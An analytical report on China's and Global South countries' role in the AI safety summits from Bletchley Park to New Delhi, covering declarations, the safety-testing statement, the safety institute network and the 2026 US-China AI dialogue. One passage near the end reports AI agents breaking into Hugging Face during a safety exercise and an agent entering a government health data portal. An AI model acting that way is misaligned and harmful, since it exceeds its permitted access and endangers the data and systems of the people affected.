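Clifford also recalled that China was very keen for its academics and some companies to attend, which the British had not taken for granted. The UK government listed four Chinese organisations besides the Chinese state: the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. Baidu, whose ErnieBot was then China's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT, was not listed.

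Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the plenary. The UK government had reserved the speeches after hers for "nations at the frontier of AI development" and its own AI taskforce, so a speaking slot was a form of recognition. Gina Raimondo used her slot to announce an American AI safety institute.

Wu used his remarks to present Xi's initiative, then two weeks old. He said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation that Reuters quoted. He called for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI, and for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms, which let anyone use and modify them. The longest quotations are in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

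Drexel took the passage on equal rights as an allusion to the American chip controls, which is plausible. Wu was repeating a principle from Xi's initiative, which Beijing announced a day after the October controls and had presumably drafted before them. The earlier American controls, from 2022, would have been reason enough to include the principle.

The call for open release also suited Chinese interests. A company that is behind can build on whatever the leaders publish, and Clifford said in his interview that "open is a great strategy when you're behind". Some Western governments and companies were becoming warier of open release, because nobody can stop a malicious user from running a model that is already public. Wu's argument about developing countries required no concession from China and could win it allies. He may also have been commenting on the guest list, since Britain had chosen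 everyone on it.

Wu spoke about safety too, but outlets varied in how much of this they reported. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, put human control in its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the delegation wanted governments to give equal importance to development and security. Western reports concentrated on open source and equal rights, where Wu differed from his hosts. He had accepted the subject Britain chose and added Chinese priorities to it, roughly as one would expect from a government that had no say in the choice.

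After the plenary, the delegates split into eight roundtables. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable advances in AI capability. Three of the other chairs were ministers, from Canada, Singapore and Britain, so Britain could have asked Wu to chair one. By choosing a scientist, it gave a Chinese participant a visible role without asking other governments to attend a session chaired by a Chinese official.

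According to the UK government's published summary, Zeng's group expected AI systems to keep surprising their developers. Models can connect to other systems in so many combinations that the results are hard to foresee before release. The group therefore wanted developers to test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and did not accept potential benefits as a reason to hurry. It was cautious about open models because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after releasing it. In his closing remarks, Zeng said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open-source software such as Linux, but he wondered whether open-sourcing could continue with very large AI models.

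Within a few hours, the Chinese vice-minister had called for more open release and Zeng, a Chinese scientist, had reported serious doubts about it. This suggests that Britain got something from admitting Chinese scientists that it would not have got from the government delegation alone. It is poor evidence of a split in Beijing, because Zeng was speaking as a researcher rather than an official, and for a mixed group.

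Zeng also said that every country should have something like the new British and American safety institutes, and that the institutes should form a network. On the Thursday, a group of governments that did not include China agreed to something close to this.

The declaration was the remaining business of the first day. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), published in *China Daily*, reported that governments had agreed the text before the summit opened. The opening of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". China could sign this without giving anything up. On 6 November, *China Daily* compared the spirit of the declaration to that of Xi's initiative and highlighted its passage about using AI for good and for all. The British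 government and the Chinese press could each present the declaration as agreement with their own country's agenda.

### Thursday: two tracks and two statements

The official programme for the second day said that while Sunak's small group met, Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps".

The National expected Sunak's first session to cover priorities for the next five years. It expected the second, with the AI companies and some academics and civil society groups, to cover state-backed testing of models before release.

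The UK government published summaries of three roundtables from that day. Dowden chaired one on international priorities up to 2028, which closely resembles the first session that Sunak was supposed to lead. Donelan chaired another, where some ministers worried about deepfakes in the coming year's elections. She and Cleverly chaired a third on the benefits of AI for health, climate and development. The summaries do not name the participants, so they do not show who attended each roundtable.

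Britain issued two statements that Thursday as chair of the summit, and different groups of countries stood behind them.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Statement on the "State of the Science" report | 2 November | The countries represented at Bletchley Park | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | No |

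The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) records that the countries at the summit supported the scientific report Sunak had proposed the week before, to be led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every country had committed to nominate experts to advise on it. A week later, ministers repeated in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that all the countries attending had welcomed the project. China therefore supported one of the second day's two statements, though its officials might have agreed to this in advance.

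The other text was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries behind it were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but were not among them.

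These governments accepted a growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer tests the frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results where they safely could, exchange staff, and work towards common methods and standards. The statement is non-binding and heavily qualified, but it went further than the declaration because it described work officials could start on.

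British descriptions of who had agreed to the text varied. Sunak credited "like-minded governments and AI companies". The statement to Parliament referred to "participating countries". On the web page introducing the text, the UK government attributed the agreement to "the countries and industry leaders represented at Bletchley Park". Anyone who read only that page would conclude that China had agreed to joint safety testing with the United States.

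### Whether Wu was in the room

Thursday's events seemed to confirm the *Guardian*'s report that Chinese officials would join only the first day. Britain did not list China among the like-minded participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the leaders' group photograph. At the closing press conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had wanted China engaged in the process and had achieved that.

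The Chinese science ministry told Reuters on the Friday that Wu had been present the day before. When asked why he had not featured in the public events, the ministry referred Reuters to the British government, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The Japan Times and Kontan both carried the same Reuters report, whose only source for Wu's presence is the ministry.

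The *Guardian* had reported on a plan, which could have changed. Journalists at the summit could see who posed for photographs but had little chance to see anything else. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that the organisers had told the press not to leave the media room without permission and a government chaperone. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to an event run by the Chinese state. From the media room, journalists could not tell whether a delegate missing from the photograph had attended a closed session or gone home.

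The Chinese ministry knew where its vice-minister had been, but it had a reason to make his role sound important after weeks of complaints in the Chinese press about second-class treatment. The British government also knew where he had been, but it had reasons to keep quiet, since a denial would have offended Beijing and a confirmation would have annoyed the Conservative MPs who had opposed the invitation.

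One piece of British evidence is an official photograph of Donelan and Wu in a bilateral meeting at Bletchley Park, which ChinaTalk used to illustrate its interview, with a caption dated 2 November. If that date is correct, Wu was there on the Thursday, as his ministry said. Xinhua had reported the day before that the delegation would hold such talks.

Wu may not have met with Sunak and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris. Kontan's headline has China taking part in a "leaders' AI meeting", but the story refers to a ministerial meeting. Donelan was holding a separate session for her counterparts at the same time as Sunak's, and a vice-minister of science was much closer to being her counterpart than his. The accounts fit together most simply if Wu attended Donelan's session and missed Sunak's. But Reuters used "ministerial meeting" for the event that Sunak chaired, and may have asked the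 ministry about that one. Nobody has published an attendance list, so this remains a fairly good guess.

### Why Britain did not show him

Reuters offered some possible reasons for Wu's absence from public view. The best supported is that certain sessions were only for allies, as Dowden had said on the Wednesday. The *Guardian* had described such an arrangement in October, *The National*'s list of expected guests did not include China, and Clifford later said that Britain had always intended a separate Western layer. The testing statement also refers to cooperation with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had a stronger claim on capability than most of the countries that took part, so it must have been left out because its interests were not seen as aligned.

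Even so, friendship with Britain was not enough for a country to be included, because Sunak also wanted the meeting to be small. New Zealand and Switzerland came to the summit but were not part of the testing statement. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 18 were missing from it, including India, Brazil and Israel.

Another suggestion was that Britain wanted to present a united front, and China had not backed the testing agreement. China did not back it, and the Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why. But there is no public evidence that Britain ever offered China the text, and nobody takes the absence of Kenya or Ireland as a refusal. The timing also counts against this explanation, because the press reported the plan for a like-minded session a week before the agreement came out. For the explanation to hold, China would have to have turned down a draft in October, which is possible because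 the sherpas were negotiating then.

It is also unclear what China would have objected to. Xi's own initiative supported a system for testing and assessing AI according to the level of risk. Under the statement, each government would oversee tests of models developed in its own country, so China would not have had to open its models to foreign inspectors. The awkward part was probably that China would have been promising to exchange staff and test results on national security risks with the United States, two weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls. The US government would surely have disliked this even more than the Chinese government.

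The last suggested explanation was protocol, because Wu was junior to the others at Thursday's meeting. This might explain Wu's absence from the family photograph, since a vice-minister would look out of place beside Harris and the president of the European Commission. It does not explain why China was missing from the testing statement, which was joined by governments, not individual officials. Wu had also shared a stage on Wednesday with Raimondo, a member of the US cabinet, despite his lower rank. Britain had let Beijing choose its representative, so if rank was the obstacle, China was partly responsible for it. If protocol had been the only reason, the British spokesperson could have said so without offending anyone.

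### What each side gained and lost

After China signed the declaration, Sunak told reporters, "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China," and added that others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong." The signature proved the second group wrong, but it did less to answer opponents of the invitation, who had doubted that China would keep its word. The political trouble passed quickly. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that the prime minister seemed to have survived the controversy. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and credited Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

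Keeping China out of the testing talks also had a drawback for Britain, by Sunak's own argument for inviting it. China joined only the broad agreement, which contained no arrangements for testing, so Britain had no practical agreement that covered Chinese models. Britain's silence about Thursday did not help either, because it left the Chinese ministry as the only government body willing to say what had happened.

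The United States and the other allies gave up very little. They had to share a platform with a Chinese official who criticised their export policy, politely and without naming it, but they kept the testing work to themselves. Drexel thought that even narrow cooperation might be difficult. American diplomats often complained to him that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. Robert Trager thought that a narrow agreement could survive a bad relationship, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had. Admitting China to only some sessions was at least consistent with Trager's view, because it did not require the two powers to trust each other.

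China received an international audience for Xi's initiative, a declaration its newspapers could praise, and the right to nominate an expert to advise on the scientific report. Its researchers and companies met people they would not otherwise have met. Clifford believed the summit had also encouraged more "track two" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between academics and other private experts.

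In return China accepted a visibly lower status, which its press had called unacceptable before the summit. Its absence from the testing work was probably the more lasting loss. The governments doing that work were starting to decide how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and such methods tend to become standards. By October 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Britain's safety institute had become the blueprint for a growing network of institutes in other countries.

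## China at the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China has taken part in every AI summit since Bletchley Park. It signed nothing in Seoul in May 2024, then endorsed the main statement in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later. Meanwhile, a group of American allies set up a network that excluded China to test advanced models, and China expanded its own forums. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss AI directly, outside the summits.

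| Summit | Invited | Head of delegation | Sessions | Texts endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Spoke at the first day's plenary; according to his ministry, also attended on the second day | Bletchley Declaration and "State of the Science" statement, but not the safety testing statement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | Not given in the official list | Probably the ministers' session | None |
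| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier | Gave a speech to the summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology | Spoke at the plenary on 19 February; a Chinese expert sat on a preparatory working group | New Delhi Declaration |

### Seoul

The Seoul row is the least certain because the UK government's list of participants names governments and organisations but no individuals. China is one of the 20 governments listed. The list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent, but not Alibaba, which went to Bletchley. It does not show who led the Chinese delegation or which of the two main sessions the delegation joined.

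On 21 May the leaders met by video and agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on the science of AI safety. The text, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), opens by naming ten countries and the EU. The same ten and the EU had backed the safety testing statement at Bletchley in 2023, so South Korea and Britain kept the like-minded group unchanged.

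The ministers' session the next day included more countries. Its outcome document, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), lists 27 countries and the EU in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. All 20 governments on the participants list except China signed it. Eight countries that were not on the list also signed, including Chile, Indonesia and Kenya, so the list is incomplete. China most likely attended this session, since the leaders' session seems to have been only for the like-minded group.

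It is unclear why China did not support the ministers' statement. One possible reason is the wording on political values. The leaders' declaration, in the UK government's version, calls for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". But China had no part in that text, and the Bletchley Declaration, which it did sign, also mentions human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates supported the ministers' statement, so evidently a government did not have to be democratic to accept it.

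The order of the meetings may have mattered more. At Seoul the small group met first, the reverse of Bletchley. A Chinese signature on 22 May would have looked like approval of a programme that the like-minded countries had settled the day before, and Chinese commentators had already complained about American "small circles" in 2023. China's growing confidence may also have played a part. Matt Clifford, one of Britain's two negotiators for Bletchley, thought it would have made even the Bletchley Declaration impossible to agree a few months later, and Seoul took place a little over six months after Bletchley. Both explanations fit what happened, but there is no direct evidence for either.

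China had some presence in the Seoul outcome documents because a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other developers in making voluntary safety commitments.

### Paris

China sent its most senior delegate of the series, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, to Paris. He ranked well above the vice-ministers who went to Bletchley and New Delhi. His rank suited the occasion, since France had invited heads of state and government to a large plenary in the Grand Palais. China also had more to show than in 2023. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled o1, one of OpenAI's best at the time, and several European governments had begun to talk about backing their own national champions.

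Zhang told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share its achievements in AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned other governments against working with "authoritarian regimes" on the technology, which most listeners took to mean China. Britain had kept Wu out of the photographs with Vance's predecessor, Kamala Harris, but France let the American and Chinese delegates speak at the same event and disagree in public.

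China then signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI with 57 other countries. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had argued for including China in 2023.

### New Delhi

India had more difficult relations with China than any earlier host. Their soldiers had clashed on the disputed border in 2020, and relations had only recently begun to recover. At the end of December 2025, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, confirmed that his government had formally invited China. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* described the invitation as a sign that ties were gradually improving. Global Times (2025) cited analysts who saw it as an Indian effort to engage a major player in AI.

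The Indian consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, linked China's participation to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to China in August 2025 for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy* quotes him on the "growing positive momentum" between the two countries. Sunak had defended his invitation by arguing that no serious AI strategy could do without China. His argument would apply even if relations with Beijing were terrible, whereas an invitation that depends on good relations could lapse if they worsened.

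As in 2023, the public had to wait to learn who would attend. On 5 February, eleven days before the opening, The Free Press Journal's *China Likely To Send Delegation To India's AI Summit Amid Improving Ties* (2026) reported that there was still no official confirmation that China would attend. Chen Jiachang led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February. He presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, as Wu had done at Bletchley, and promised to support AI development in the Global South.

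China also took part in the preparation. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing was the Chinese expert in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", one of seven that India set up. His institute, I-AIIG, reports in *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) that he joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. The institute is describing its own staff and does not show which recommendations India accepted. Even so, Liang's role is closer to the joint authorship that some experts at the GovAI workshop had hoped for in 2023 than any role China is known to have had at Bletchley.

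Few Chinese guests attended beyond the official delegation. According to the newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, one participant found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. China had been keen to bring its academics and companies to Bletchley, so the clash of dates was a loss for China as well as for anyone who had hoped to meet Chinese developers.

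The New Delhi Declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, and both the United States and China supported it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 supporting countries and international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, with China fifteenth in alphabetical order. The additional name is Bangladesh, which signed late. Costa Rica and Guatemala also signed late, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

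Signing required few concessions from China. Signatories promise cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", and the declaration describes most of its initiatives as voluntary. It does not mention human rights or democratic values. The word "democratic" appears in the title of a charter on the "Democratic Diffusion of AI", where it refers to wider access to the technology. New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley where the United States and China endorsed the same main text, but the language is so general that their agreement is little evidence of how far they would cooperate.

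### The network of safety institutes

The most lasting institution to come out of the summits is a network of AI safety institutes, and China does not belong to it. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and develops better tests. Britain announced the first around the time of the Bletchley summit. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and all of them joined the Seoul agreement to work together, according to the UK government's press release.

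That agreement is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the Seoul Declaration. Its opening paragraph acknowledges the safety testing statement from the "Bletchley Leaders' Session" of 2 November 2023. The network therefore grew out of the session that Britain held without publicly including China.

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was a member, although it had not been among the leaders at Seoul, so the founders were willing to admit a country from outside the original group. But Kenya has no frontier AI developer, and sharing test methods with it carried little commercial or military risk.

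The case for keeping China out of the institutes' work is stronger than it was for a ministers' roundtable, because the institutes handle test methods and results that could help an attacker. The Statement of Intent also bases the work on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and the members would have had to trust China to share its own results in return.

China's absence from the network limits what its members can learn. They can download and test the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they cannot see what Chinese developers learn from tests before release. They also cannot easily agree with Beijing on what counts as a dangerous result. Yet the network resembles the one that a Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, had called for at Bletchley.

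Some forms of cooperation would avoid most of the security problem. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) summarised three proposals from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. Governments could agree on how their safety authorities would meet and prepare for emergencies, set up a system to stop the development and release of models above a certain level of risk, and fund independent research into ways of checking developers' safety tests. Singer thought these steps were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities, but he still wanted Britain to examine each technical exchange for that risk. The proposal on emergencies resembles the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026.

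### China's own forums

China responded to the institutes with a domestic counterpart. In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, Chinese universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. This coalition of existing organisations gives foreign institutes a point of contact in China. The word "development" in its name reflects Beijing's usual insistence that safety should not hold back poorer countries or China itself.

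China's largest AI forum, the World AI Conference, is older than the AI summits. It has been held in Shanghai every year since 2018 and is part trade fair, part political meeting. At the July 2025 conference, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. A permanent organisation would have members and a secretariat, which the summit series lacks. It would also give China a say in who gets in and what the meetings are about, as Britain had in 2023.

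China sponsored a 2024 UN resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, and Chen promised in New Delhi to help carry it out. The UN suits China's argument about equal rights because every state is a member and no host can restrict the sessions to friendly countries.

Air Street Press, the investors' blog that opposed the 2023 invitation, had warned that China liked to move technical decisions into bodies where only governments have a vote. China's proposal for a new intergovernmental organisation fits that warning. A simpler explanation is also possible, since a country left out of one institution has a reason to start another. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to look at the rules China proposes, especially whether they would give companies and independent scientists any influence.

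Because China has its own forums, it also has less to lose by staying away from a summit, and a host that offers it a minor role has less leverage than Britain had in 2023.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to launch a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would produce a "protocol", in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The American company Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release for fear that hackers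 would exploit it.

Bessent was also handling trade with China, and the AI talks developed alongside the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during economic consultations in September, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington.

At the Washington summit later that month, the two sides set a timetable for the talks. The White House said they would meet by November and called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement.

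The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described what this would require in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to run the channel, perhaps within their existing safety institutions.

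Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in the other country. By the autumn of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

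Bessent described a wider purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The United States and its allies had kept the subject of testing to themselves at Bletchley, but three years later an American cabinet member was proposing to discuss it directly with China. Exchanging best practices is much less than sharing results, which the allies had planned to do, but Bessent's remark weakens the idea that testing is too sensitive to discuss with Chinese officials at all.

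Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and China had threatened countermeasures. Similarly, in October 2023, the US had issued new chip controls two weeks before Bletchley. Both times China complained and the meeting went ahead.

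Afterwards Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out many decisions in which militaries could use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summarises the Chinese account as calling for AI to stay under human control and for closer coordination on its risks.

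The reports from Shenzhen describe an hour-long meeting between the two presidents but mention no separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that the incident channel had been agreed "in principle" and that its scope and operation were still unclear. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, said the details were expected within days. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

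Trump rejected global regulation of AI in his speech in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government was therefore willing to discuss AI risks with China but opposed common rules for all countries. In 2023 Bletchley was one of very few places where American and Chinese officials could discuss frontier AI, which gave Britain some influence. Now that the two powers hold bilateral talks, a summit host has less to offer them, although other governments are still not part of those talks.

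### Whether the 2023 invitation made the difference

Supporters of Sunak's decision can point to China's attendance at four summits in a row and its signature on the main text at three of them. Singer wrote in October 2024 that China's leaders "repeatedly praise" Bletchley's role in governing AI, and that policymakers and analysts had seen growing concern about catastrophic risks in China's AI community since the summit. The praise is weak evidence, because China has reason to praise an event that recognised it as a leading AI power. The growing concern would be stronger evidence if Bletchley helped to cause it.

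Singer found similar concern among China's leaders and emphasizes the Third Plenum of July 2024, where the Communist Party set out its long-term economic and social plans. The plenum's decision stressed the need for a regulatory body for AI safety and linked the subject to national security. An official study guide, which Xi helped to edit, repeated the link. The Party had its own reasons to worry about a technology that might help terrorists or escape control, and those reasons probably did not come from the two-day summit at Bletchley Park.

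The order of events also supports the view that Beijing would have engaged anyway. The World AI Conference began five years before Bletchley. China regulated generative AI in the summer of 2023, and Xi announced his governance initiative before his vice-minister left for England. Chen was still presenting that initiative in New Delhi in 2026, so China's position had changed little since Bletchley. The dialogue with Washington grew out of presidential meetings and trade negotiations, and reports on it do not trace it to the AI summits.

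Seoul is an especially useful test of whether the invitation to Bletchley had secured China's commitment to the AI safety agenda, because Britain was again a host, safety was still a central subject, and only six months had passed. If the invitation had secured that commitment, a second signature should have been fairly easy to get, but China attended without signing anything. It signed again in Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts gave more attention to development and access, the subjects its own initiative stressed.

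The claim that China would have engaged anyway has a weakness too, because China could have engaged with AI risks in general without taking part in these summits. It could not have attended Bletchley without an invitation. If Britain had limited the first summit to like-minded countries, South Korea might well have done the same with the second, since it kept the leaders' group unchanged. China would then have had no part in the Bletchley Declaration or in nominating an expert to advise on the scientific report. It would probably have put more effort into Shanghai and the UN, and sooner.

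France and India would probably have invited China even if Britain had not done so in 2023. Both wanted very large summits, and by 2025 leaving out the home of DeepSeek would have been hard to justify. The 2023 invitation therefore seems to have mattered most for the first two summits and for what later hosts considered normal. Sunak had to explain to his own party why China was coming. By December 2025 an Indian official could confirm China's invitation at a routine press briefing, even though Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought each other five years earlier.

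## Which governments of the Global South were invited

Britain invited seven governments from the Global South to Bletchley Park in 2023, and 39 endorsed India's declaration in 2026. Most of that increase came from growth in the total number of countries involved. Global South countries made up between 27 and 30 per cent of those backing the most widely signed text at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and 43 per cent in New Delhi. They make up more than half of the UN's members.

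These figures cover Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South, South-East and Central Asia. They exclude Singapore, China, the Middle East and the Pacific islands. Adding Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would raise the Bletchley figure from seven to ten. Fiji is the only Pacific island country that has signed anything.

| List | Countries on it | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | South, South-East and Central Asia | Total |
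|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, invited governments | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil | India, Indonesia, Philippines | 7 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil, Chile | India, Indonesia, Philippines | 8 |
| Seoul, published participants | 20 | Rwanda | None | India, Philippines | 3 |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Chile, Mexico | India, Indonesia, Philippines | 8 |
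| Paris statement | 58 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand | 16 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Philippines, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 39 |

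### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK government last updated its Bletchley guest list on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit. Besides the 27 governments, it includes seven multilateral organisations, among them the Council of Europe and the OECD. It does not include the African Union or ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, is listed under academia and civil society.

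The list of countries behind the declaration, published a day later, differs from the guest list by including Chile and omitting New Zealand. Chile may have been a late addition. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a ministerial summit on AI ethics that Chile hosted for Latin America and the Caribbean that October, so the country had recently shown interest in the subject.

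Britain's stated reason for its choice of countries does not fit the list very well. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to "leading AI nations" and quotes Sunak on "the world's greatest AI powers". Those phrases describe the United States and China, but hardly Rwanda. Diplomatic ties are a better guide, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all belong to the Commonwealth, and Rwanda leads its AI consortium, set up in April 2023. All three had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji, but so did ten other African countries, including Egypt and Ghana.

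The UK government's published list for Seoul suggests that Global South participation had fallen sharply by the second summit, less than seven months after Bletchley. Of the seven Global South governments Britain had invited to Bletchley, only India, the Philippines and Rwanda are among the 20 governments listed. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria are missing.

The drop comes mostly from that list being incomplete. Eight governments signed the ministers' statement but were not on the list, and five of them were from the Global South: Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. According to the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers based the statement on the discussion in their session, so these five probably took part in that session. Britain updated its list three weeks after the summit without adding them. Going by the statement, eight Global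 South countries attended the Seoul summit, the same number that had backed the Bletchley Declaration, with Mexico in place of Brazil.

Brazil appears not to have attended, although South Korea and Britain had invited it. Digital Watch's *Emerging challenges and diminished attendance at the second global AI safety summit* reported beforehand that Brazil, Canada and the Netherlands had declined their invitations or were still considering them. Canada later attended and signed, and the Netherlands signed but did not appear on the list. Brazil neither signed nor appeared on the list. It chaired the G20 that year and was working on AI there, which may have made a small summit in Seoul less of a priority.

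The sharper divide at Seoul was between the leaders' session and the ministers' session the next day. None of the ten countries in the leaders' session came from the Global South, and neither did any of the countries that backed the safety testing statement at Bletchley. In their statement, the ministers encouraged "the participation of developing countries in joint efforts and discussions".

### Paris and New Delhi

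India was the first country of the Global South to chair one of the AI summits. Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with Emmanuel Macron in February 2025 and called there for everyone, especially people in the Global South, to have access to AI. A year later, his government hosted the next summit on its own.

The Paris statement had twice as many signatories from the Global South as the earlier texts, but also about twice as many overall. Four of the new signatories, Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal, had once been under French rule. The Philippines, which had backed the main texts at Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign. The African Union's commission did, which gave Africa some collective presence it had lacked at Bletchley.

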